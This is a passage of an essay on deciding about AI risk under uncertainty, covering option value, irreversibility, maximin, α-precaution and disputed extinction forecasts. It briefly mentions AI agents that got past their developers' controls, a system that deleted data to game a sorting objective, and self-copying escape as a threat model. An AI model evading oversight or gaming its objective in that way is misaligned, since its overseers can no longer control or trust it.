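*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two concepts of "option value", one from environmental economics and one from the theory of investment. The environmental concept, quasi-option value, is the gain from learning for someone who has already decided to wait. If the developer waited but learned nothing, deploying for the one remaining period would be worth 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, so they would never deploy and would get zero. With perfect tests they get 9.5, so the quasi-option value is 9.5. The investment concept, named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, compares waiting with the best the developer could do by making a final decision today, which gives a value of 0.5. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who relied on the larger one and paid 9 for the delay would pay far more than the developer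 gains by waiting instead of deciding today.

Spending on prevention can be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad made this point in 1996 in work on climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a company that builds an expensive clean power plant can't get its money back if the plant turns out to be unnecessary, which is a reason to wait. The prospect of learning more strengthens both the reason to act early and the reason to wait.

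Suppose a safeguard costs 8 units, which nobody can recover, and there is a 20% chance that the danger it guards against is real. Everyone will know by next year whether it is. Buying the safeguard now costs 8, while waiting means buying it only if the danger proves real. If the danger would do 20 units of harm in the meantime, waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × (20 + 8) = 5.6, so it is better to wait. If it would do 40 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.2 × (40 + 8) = 9.6, so it is better to buy now. When the danger is extinction, buying now is usually better, unless extinction is very unlikely within the year. For smaller harms, sunk costs can be a good reason to delay expensive safeguards while adopting cheap ones at once.

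### Why the prospect of learning can make people less cautious

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions and for cases where benefits rise in direct proportion to the size of the step. The result is less secure for the many real decisions about how large a step to take, where benefits grow more slowly as the step gets larger. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) review the later work in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* and define the effect more generally. Under their definition, the effect holds if people who expect to learn more take a first step that leaves them at least as flexible as the step they would take if they expected to learn less.

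In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for whether better information calls for a smaller or larger first step. It depends on how much a slightly bigger first step changes the best result people can expect from the second period, given what they have learned by then. If that change is a concave function of the probabilities they hold after learning, meaning a curve that bends downwards, better information calls for a smaller first step or leaves it the same. If the curve bends upwards, better information calls for a larger one. This is because learning spreads out the beliefs people may end up with, since the news could be good or bad, which lowers the average of a downward-bending curve and raises the average of an upward-bending one.

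Epstein considers a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. When the firm expects to learn the price, it buys fewer machines if workers can easily do the machines' job, since it can make up the difference with workers later, and more machines if they can't. Narain and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the irreversibility effect, despite appearances, because the choice that leaves a firm most flexible can depend on its technology. The same may be true of a government preparing for AI. It would have more options later if it spent more now on training inspectors, before knowing whether it will need them.

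Attitudes to risk can also reverse the effect. In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found that, for small risks, the prospect of better information makes people more cautious now only if their prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means, roughly, how much more people save when their future income becomes less certain. In a standard model, someone who consumes c and has relative risk aversion r has risk aversion of r ÷ c and prudence of (r + 1) ÷ c. The condition is then r + 1 > 2r, which holds only when r is below 1.

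Someone with an r of 2 fails this test, because their prudence is 3 ÷ c and twice their risk aversion is 4 ÷ c. They would take a bigger risk today if they expected better information tomorrow, because someone who knows they will have warning of trouble can keep a smaller reserve against it.

Economists often use values of r above 1, so this could be a serious limitation. Narain and colleagues reply that the condition is sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so people who don't meet it may still become more cautious. They think the exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which occurs when people are very reluctant to let their consumption vary between periods. It also gives a simpler test: the effect holds if greater flexibility makes information more valuable.

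These exceptions probably matter little for a single decision about whether to launch a system that might kill everyone, because that choice is close to all-or-nothing. They matter more for decisions about how quickly to spread ordinary AI systems through an economy.

### Does time alone teach us anything?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied the irreversibility effect to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it won't be able to switch back. The damage in each sector grows with the technology's capabilities.

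People in the model learn just by waiting. The longer they go without a disaster, the less they expect one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 uneventful years, the chance falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule, and after 40 years to about 3%. As the chance falls, people should let the technology into more sectors, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

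The example assumes that damages would be one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60, because the potential for damage also grows faster and a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Under the paper's formula, the faster-growing technology should enter its first sectors at about year 9, and the slower-growing one at about year 18. By year 30, though, only about 14% of sectors should be using the faster-growing one, compared with 29% for the other. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

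Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman warn readers to interpret these conclusions with caution, and the assumption about learning deserves particular scrutiny. In the model, a decade without disaster reassures people even if hardly anyone has used the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The model also treats the danger as a fixed property of the technology, so each safe year is evidence about every later year. But AI developers keep releasing more capable systems, and 20 safe years with weak systems may not be much evidence about a strong one.

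The economist Joshua Gans changes the assumption about learning and gets quite different advice. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, supposes that people discover harms mainly by using AI, so that the more widely they adopt it in the first period, the likelier they are to find out whether it is harmful. He compares this with learning in a laboratory, where discovery doesn't depend on adoption. An optimist in the table is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm on today's evidence, and a pessimist expects the reverse. The entries show how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption:

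| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for all but strong pessimists |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Suppose AI yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods at full adoption and, if it is harmful, also does 40 units of damage in each. Ignore discounting, and suppose that nobody can reverse adoption. If people cannot learn whether AI is harmful, they should adopt it fully when the chance of harm is below 25% and otherwise not at all. If they can learn by using it, and the chance of harm is 20%, they should adopt it in about two thirds of cases, holding back to limit the damage if it turns out to be harmful. If the chance is 26%, they should still adopt it in about 47% of cases, accepting a small expected loss at first because they may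 learn that it is harmless.

Gans thinks laboratory learning works well for things like drugs and building materials, where the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory. It works less well when the effects depend on how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's habits once millions use it.

His model deals with harms such as misinformation and job losses, where people survive to act on what they discover. Whether we can extend it to catastrophic risks depends on whether a small trial would do only a small amount of damage. Return to the system with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and suppose the developer releases it to a tenth of its users in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe. If the harm is also a tenth as large, the trial is almost as good as perfect laboratory tests:

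Small trial, small harm: 0.95 × (1 + 10) − (0.05 × 20) = 10.45 − 1 = 9.45

But if a single copy could do all the damage, the trial is worth very little:

Small trial, full harm: 0.95 × (1 + 10) − (0.05 × 200) = 10.45 − 10 = 0.45

A small trial is a good way to find out whether an AI tutor makes pupils lazier. Someone worried that a system might copy itself and escape its developer's control has to rely instead on laboratory tests or on experience with weaker systems.

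### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger, but it may ignore part of the harm to everyone else or gain more than its share of the benefits.

The regulator first works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. It then makes that path a ceiling for the firm, and revises the ceiling as new evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well under this ceiling as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, however the firm learns and however much of the harm it ignores. This is because the firm will stay below the ceiling only if it has seen a reason to, and since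 it worries less about the harm than society does, that reason would also justify society in going slower. The ceiling is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

The guarantee depends on how good the regulator's information is. If the regulator has badly underestimated the danger, the ceiling will be too high, and a firm that ignores most of the harm may go right up to it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper from the same project, stresses that regulators often can't tell in advance what an industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything at all. It finds that rules without a hard limit on quantity can do extremely badly in the worst case, which is a reason to prefer a cap to a tax when learning is this unpredictable.

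Koh and Sanguanmoo also point out that waiting can give people time to make a technology safer as well as to learn how dangerous it is. In the two-period example, if engineers could repair every dangerous system they found during the wait, the developer could deploy all of them in the second period, and waiting would be worth 10 instead of 9.5. Anyone who argues for delay on these grounds should say who would do the repairs and why they would finish in time.

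### When people are unsure what they want

So far the uncertainty has been about facts, but Bostrom applies option value to uncertainty about values, much as Ord does when he argues for leaving the big choices to later generations. Bostrom sees "great option value" in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it, an ability that an existential catastrophe would destroy.

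He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish about its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked ideal but was terribly flawed. A powerful AI system that did exactly as people asked would create much the same problem.

Suppose two visions of the future are equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth 10, so choosing now has an expected value of 55. If reflection would raise the chance of choosing correctly to 80%, waiting would be worth (0.8 × 100) + (0.2 × 10) = 82, so people should be willing to give up as much as 27 units to be able to reflect. But if propaganda or bad incentives distorted their values while they waited and cut the chance of choosing correctly to 40%, waiting would be worth only 46.

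Bostrom allows for this. He wants humanity to gain better judgement, more ability to cooperate and more technology without corrupting its values. He also thinks the quickest route may not be the safest, since people might discover some very destructive technology before they had learned to cooperate well enough to control it. His argument, like Ord's, is less useful for deciding how long to delay a particular AI system, because nobody expects to settle the nature of a good future within a few months.

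### What will we know after the wait that we don't know now?

Anyone who uses option value to argue for a delay should be able to answer this question. The 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 answers it only in part. It asked AI laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Those protocols might have made later systems safer, which is a respectable reason for a pause, but the letter doesn't identify anything people would have learned about how dangerous the systems were.

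A fuller answer would include a specific finding, such as whether a test for hidden goals catches models that researchers have deliberately given them. It would also include an estimate of the chance of getting that finding within the six months, and which results would lead people to go ahead or to stop. The wait has no option value if they would make the same decision whatever they found.

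## Deciding without probabilities: the maximin rule and its conditions

The developer in the two-period example could choose between deploying a system and testing it because they knew there was a 5% chance that the system was dangerous. If nobody can estimate that probability, the expected value of each option can't be calculated. Conclusion (c), that the mere possibility of an irreversible catastrophe is reason enough to act, has its best chance of being right in this situation.

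The philosopher Hans Jonas defended something close to the maximin rule as a moral duty. Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, defended a narrower version as a sensible way to choose under Knightian uncertainty.

### Jonas on good and bad forecasts

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas argues that when forecasts disagree and humanity's existence is at stake, people should act on the bad one. The title of one section, "Prevalence of the Bad over the Good Prognosis", summarizes this rule.

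Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains Jonas's reasoning. The effects of human action used to stay fairly close in time and place. Modern technology can alter the whole biosphere and our own genes, often irreversibly, and its effects reach further into the future than anyone can predict. Jonas thought science would never remove this uncertainty. He therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine the worst as fully as they can and use their fear to recognize what they must protect. Above all, they must protect "the permanence of genuine human life", a duty Jonas considered absolute. On Guillaume's reading, the mere possibility of the worst case is therefore enough, and its probability is not decisive.

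Dinneen (2014) writes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the foundation of the precautionary principle. Guillaume thinks Jonas wanted something much stronger. Governments applying the principle limit their measures by cost and expect to revise them as scientists learn more, while Jonas expected the uncertainty to last and allowed no limit based on cost.

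Jonas also argued that it is unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). This is fair to people whose warnings worked. But if somebody may have averted any disaster that doesn't happen, we can no longer tell good warnings from bad ones in the usual way, by checking whether the disaster happened.

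More seriously, Jonas's rule places no limit on what people may have to give up. Guillaume doubts that anyone has worked out how a democracy would apply it. Jonas himself considered whether stopping an ecological crisis might require tyranny, or a "noble lie" told to the public. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings too, meant to make people change their ways while they still have a choice. That may be what Jonas intended, but someone who accepts an absolute duty and ignores probabilities has little basis for objecting to tyranny if it seems necessary.

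### Rawls's three conditions and Gardiner's principle

Gardiner's version has limits built into it. He took them from John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* to argue about how people would design a society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Rawls called maximin an unusual rule, which makes sense only in special circumstances:

1. People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
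2. They care little for anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options they would reject have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree. In 2006 Gardiner turned the conditions into what he called a core precautionary principle, under which people should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold.

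He illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. If you pick A, you will either receive $100 or get shot. If you pick B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin you pick B, because its worst outcome, a slap on the wrist, is better than getting shot, the worst outcome of A.

Knowing the probabilities could change this. Suppose you think getting shot is as bad as losing $10 million, and you know that option A has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting you shot. That risk lowers A's expected value by $1, to about $99, while B is worth at most $50. If B were a sure $50, the two options would tie when the chance of getting shot was about 1 in 200,000. But in Gardiner's case, picking B seems clearly right, because you have no idea what the chance is, an extra $50 won't change your life, and only A could kill you.

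Real cases are harder to classify. Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions reasonably well, and the political theorist Jon Elster argued for applying maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples. Modified crops could have provided cheap food for very poor people, so the losses from strict precaution were larger than "care little for the gains" suggests. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices match them better than any single principle.

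### Does advanced AI meet the conditions?

AI most easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since human extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But Gardiner's option B had no terrible outcome. If holding back AI could also end in catastrophe, maximin may not favour holding back.

The condition about missing probabilities is partly met. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

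| | Lower quarter ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The table doesn't provide a single reliable figure. But someone who trusts the forecasters enough to say that the answer probably lies between 0.1% and 12% faces bounded uncertainty and knows more than Rawls's condition assumes.

Of the conditions for maximin, AI least satisfies the one about gains, which is that we care little for what we would give up. For climate change, Gardiner could argue that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was manageable. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A patient whose disease AI might help to cure cares a good deal about those gains. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls such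 prospects "miracles" and says they may be the mirror image of worst cases. If we count extinction as a reason to stop even though nobody can assign it a probability, it seems we should also count a cure of unknown probability as a reason to go on.

How far AI fails this condition depends on the policy. We might lose so little from two months of safety tests that most people wouldn't mind, while a permanent ban would rule out every benefit that only advanced AI could bring. So we should apply the condition to each precaution rather than to AI as a whole.

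The law professor Matthew Tokson thinks AI is a prime case for maximin. In Tokson (2024), *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, he argues that AI's future is uncertain, that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, and that real regulation is therefore better than waiting until someone can measure the costs and benefits. He supported California's bill SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and called it a small step in the right direction.

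Maximin may not lead to small steps. In the two-period example, deploying now could bring a loss of 200, while never deploying brings zero. If the tests are perfect, the worst outcome of waiting for their results is also zero. But if there is any chance they miss a dangerous system, the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 200 as well, and maximin rules out ever deploying. This would be true even if a safe system yielded a million units instead of 10.

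Tokson doesn't go that far, since he allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it impeded were likely to outweigh the harms. This concession is sensible, but it means he is weighing both sides, and his case for SB 1047 depends partly on the bill's modest cost.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, from weakest to strongest, and rejects or qualifies most of them.

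One objection to the maximin rule is that it is trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should pay it, and they don't need a rule to see that. In the disputed cases, precaution requires large sacrifices, so Rawls's condition about gains fails. A defender of maximin can drop that condition, but then has to explain why people should make those sacrifices to avoid a danger of unknown size. Sunstein thinks it is far from obvious that they should. For example, anyone who wanted to eliminate the worst case for every pandemic might have to order people to stay at home day after day.

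Economists who criticised Rawls, including John Harsanyi, raised the next objection. In Harsanyi's 1975 example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. Getting to Chicago means flying, and the plane might crash, so someone who follows maximin has to take the dull job. The economists concluded that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow such a rule.

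If a gamble has equal stakes and a one in a million chance of losing, someone who weighs the loss k times as heavily as the gain will refuse it only when k is above 999,999. Someone following maximin refuses however small the chance of losing and however large the prize, so their k would have to be infinite.

Sunstein answers that the objection relies on probabilities we don't have. We think the Chicago job is worth the flight because we know how rarely planes crash. If we had no idea whether one flight in three crashed or one in ten million, refusing to fly would look much less neurotic. He accepts that the objection regains some force under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin could still lead them to spend almost anything to remove it.

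*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) makes the related criticism that stronger forms of precaution treat some values as protected, meaning that people refuse to trade them for anything else. This breaks the continuity axiom of standard decision theory. Under that axiom, if you prefer $100 to $50, and $50 to getting shot, there must be some chance of getting shot, however small, that you would accept for the extra $50. People accept similar risks whenever they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop.

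A more radical objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, wrote that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. In the two-period example, a developer who deploys the system acts as if the chance of danger were below 4.8%.

Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strange noises, but this doesn't show that the dogs have good grounds for those probabilities. Elster similarly argues that a political scientist pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 could produce a number, but nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein sees no basis for anyone to say whether the probability of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

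I think Sunstein is right that a choice doesn't prove the chooser knows anything.

But Friedman's point still matters in practice, because the developer has to do something, and whichever option they pick is right for some probabilities and wrong for others. Someone who follows maximin and never deploys is also acting as if the danger were above a certain level, even if they decline to name that level.

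Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say something about the chance of catastrophe, such as that it is between 1% and 5%. If so, Gardiner's principle applies only in exotic cases. Sunstein largely accepts this, but adds that such cases do arise and that we face some now.

He himself concludes that people can do a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. People following maximin would take the first, but that makes sense only if the drop from −5 to −6 matters a great deal, for instance because it is the difference between life and death. If the drop hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, they should take the second.

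Maximin therefore fits best when the worst cases differ greatly and people lose little by following it. In the two-period example with perfect tests, waiting avoids a possible loss of 200 and gives up 10, so maximin fits quite well. If a safe system would yield 1,000 in each period, waiting would give up 1,000 to avoid the same loss, so maximin would be hard to defend.

Sunstein also warns about using the rule repeatedly. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser but still extremely bad dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends whatever it takes to remove the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the dangers that are very likely to happen. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

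### What makes a threat realistic?

Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. Without this requirement, people would have to take precautions against anything they could imagine. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for decisions about climate, says that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that precaution needs a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched fantasy.

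The requirement makes Gardiner's principle more sensible, but it may also bring back the probabilities that the principle was meant to avoid. Someone who dismisses an alien invasion but takes an AI takeover seriously seems to think the takeover is more likely. If "realistic" means, for example, "more likely than one in a million", then the principle relies on a probability threshold that Gardiner does not state. It would also be odd for a danger slightly below the threshold to count for nothing when one slightly above it could determine the whole decision.

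A defender can answer that "realistic" describes the evidence for a threat, not its probability. We can ask whether the threat has a known mechanism, whether it fits what scientists already know, and whether each step could happen. A chemist may be able to say that two substances could react dangerously long before anyone can say how often they will. Similarly, someone could point to AI agents that have already got around their developers' controls and argue that loss of control is more than a fantasy, without estimating how likely it is.

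This answer works for fantasies, which usually have no mechanism, but less well for remote dangers that do have one. The vacuum phase transition that Bostrom used against maximin is consistent with known physics, yet nobody thinks governments should plan around it. The natural reason to leave it out is that it is extremely unlikely in any given year. So we can use evidence about mechanisms to choose which threats to examine, but deciding which of them should control policy seems to require at least a rough judgement of probability.

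Either way, Gardiner's principle is no longer the same as conclusion (c). Anyone who uses it has to show that the threat is credible and that taking the precaution means giving up little, and the mere possibility of the threat doesn't establish either.

### Working with a range

People who can't agree on one probability can often agree on a range, which is enough to make a decision if the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. Regulators can use the same analysis when benefits are uncertain. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The benefits exceed the cost throughout that range, so regulators don't need a more precise estimate to know that the regulation is worthwhile.

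The same method works for the two-period example, where the break-even probability was about 4.8%:

| Chance of danger | Deploy now | Wait and test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8 | 9.9 |
| 4% | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| 10% | −2 | 9 |

If the chance of danger lies between 1% and 4%, the developer should deploy now, whatever the exact figure. If it lies between 1% and 10%, either option could be better. A cautious developer can compare the options at the probability that is worst for each, which here is 10% for both, and will then wait, because waiting has an expected value of 9 and deploying has one of −2. This applies maximin to expected values instead of single outcomes. It is much less extreme, because a 10% chance of danger still makes the developer wait, but a mere possibility of danger would not.

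The cautious reading still ignores the lower end of the range, where waiting gives up 7.9 units. A method associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz takes both ends into account. The decision-maker chooses a weight between 0 and 1, usually written α, for the worst case, and gives the rest of the weight to the best case. For a range of 1–10%:

Deploy now: (α × −2) + ((1 − α) × 17.8) = 17.8 − 19.8α  
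Wait: (α × 9) + ((1 − α) × 9.9) = 9.9 − 0.9α

Waiting and deploying are equally good when α, the weight on the worst case, is about 0.42. A developer should wait if α is higher and deploy if it is lower. Setting α to 1 gives the cautious reading again.

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, recommends this approach to regulators and calls it the α-precautionary principle. Officials who use it answer three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should they be in balancing the two? Farber likes these questions because politicians and the public can understand them, so value judgements don't stay hidden in technical analysis.

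He applies it to climate change. Suppose warming would bring a benefit of $1 trillion at best and a loss of $1,000 trillion at worst, and α is only 0.01. Doing nothing then costs (0.01 × 1,000) − (0.99 × 1), or about $9 trillion, so even an extreme optimist should pay a lot for prevention. For nanotechnology, which could bring very large benefits as well as serious harm, he recommends research and some restrictions but not a halt to development. AI has the large benefits of his nanotechnology case and a worst case at least as bad as his climate one, so the choice of α would matter a great deal.

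Farber also gives a reason for taking the worst case seriously. In systems with strong feedback, extreme events can be much more common than a bell curve would suggest, but they are still rare enough that the data seldom show how common they are. He suggests cutting off the range of outcomes at a plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to make up for the even worse ones left out.

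At least in an example like this one, a developer who chooses α in the Hurwicz method is in effect choosing a probability. Putting a weight of 0.42 on the upper end of a range from 1% to 10% gives the same answer as assuming a probability of 1% + (0.42 × 9%), or about 4.8%. Officials may still find it easier to discuss how pessimistic they want to be than to defend a probability.

Kaivanto compares two mistakes a regulator can make, blocking a safe technology and allowing a harmful one. If the regulator can't use the available evidence to tell safe systems from harmful ones at all, it should block the technology when wrongly blocking it has a lower expected loss than wrongly allowing it. If the evidence is somewhat informative, there is also a middle zone in which the regulator should wait and monitor. Kaivanto suggests keeping new systems in that zone with regulatory sandboxes, which let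 firms test them under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. Like the small trials discussed earlier, sandboxes are safe only if a small test can do only a small amount of harm.

### Are the estimates good enough to use?

All these methods need at least a range of probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has a usable one for extinction from AI. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory, or their own judgement, and that none of these works here.

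Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. People have suggested estimating the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of similar cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the system is purely physical. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

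That leaves judgement, and a good record in forecasting elections or wars doesn't help much. A forecaster who always gives the true probability, except that they never go below 1%, would overestimate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. But Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to distinguish them from a perfectly accurate forecaster with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that produce them. And officials may not know what to do with the numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

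They also argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that governments should therefore not restrict AI development based on these estimates.

Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and that governments already act on rough estimates in dealing with pandemics and climate change. He also thinks the estimates rest on more than guesswork. A forecaster can separately estimate the chances that people build AI more capable than humans, that it is misaligned, and that this leads to extinction, and can look for precedents for each. For example, AI systems already outperform people at chess and Go. One system that developers trained to sort data quickly learned to delete it all, because that was the quickest way. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species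 have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

Dividing the problem up helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't make the answer precise. Suppose the three chances lie between 50% and 90%, between 10% and 50%, and between 5% and 50%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.25%, and multiplying the high ends gives 22.5%, 90 times as much. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents got past their developers' controls are better evidence about misalignment than anything Tokson could cite in 2024, and might narrow the range for that chance. They are much weaker evidence of how often such failures would end in extinction.

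Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the forecasting tournament, at least half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% or less. The questions may have differed, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that published forecasts make people accountable, because we can see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities usefully supplement scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they would say that skill at those forecasts is poor evidence of skill at estimating the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay argued that AI risk also lacks a baseline. For asteroids,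 we can estimate the danger if people do nothing and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. We can't do this for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

Maximin poses a problem for both sides. If Tokson is right that people can make informative estimates, Rawls's condition about missing probabilities is not fully met, and a range of estimates may serve policymakers better than maximin would. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are worthless, the condition is met, which strengthens one part of Gardiner's case for precaution. To resist that case, they have to rely on the drawbacks of restrictions and on their argument about legitimacy.

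They instead recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Making societies more resilient, which they recommended the following year in *AI as Normal Technology*, is a good example. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

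Testing before deployment would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's standard in the two-period example, because it isn't worthwhile if the risk is negligible. In that case, waiting yields 10 and deploying now yields 20. Applying their standard to every precaution amounts to setting α at 0 and deciding entirely by the best case, which is as one-sided as maximin. They defend the asymmetry by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. Someone who thinks developers are imposing a risk on everybody else would place that burden on the developers.

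## How small a probability may count

Even with a probability in hand, people have to decide whether it is large enough to matter. In the two-period example, a possible loss of 200 made waiting better only when the chance of danger was above about 4.8%, and this break-even probability falls as the loss grows. Suppose the developer counts in lives, so that a safe system saves 10 lives in each period and a dangerous one costs Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives:

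10 ÷ (10 + 10¹⁶) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

The developer should then let ten people die to avoid a one in a quadrillion chance of disaster. With Bostrom's larger figure of 10⁵² lives, the break-even probability would be about 10⁻⁵¹. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe, so the possibility of a vast and permanent loss seems to justify unlimited precaution against almost anything.

Someone who accepts this conclusion accepts fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize or loss outweighs any sure thing, however small its probability.

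### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the standard objection to fanaticism its name in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

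10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ days = 100 days

Pascal values happy days without limit and maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

The obvious reply is that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promises get bigger. Pascal does this earlier in the dialogue, when he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. To be safe from muggers, he would have to lower his credence at least as fast as the prize grows. That seems sensible for strangers' promises, but it is harder to apply to estimates of the size of humanity's future, which are based on astronomy and population figures.

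Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, uses this weakness. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes his beer also makes vaccines, and it needs £2 to pay its electricity bill, so he can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance, and the rest of the story a one in a million chance if the plague is real:

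10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10 lives

He objects that humanity has, by his estimate, a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. The pint is still worth a tenth of a life, so he buys it.

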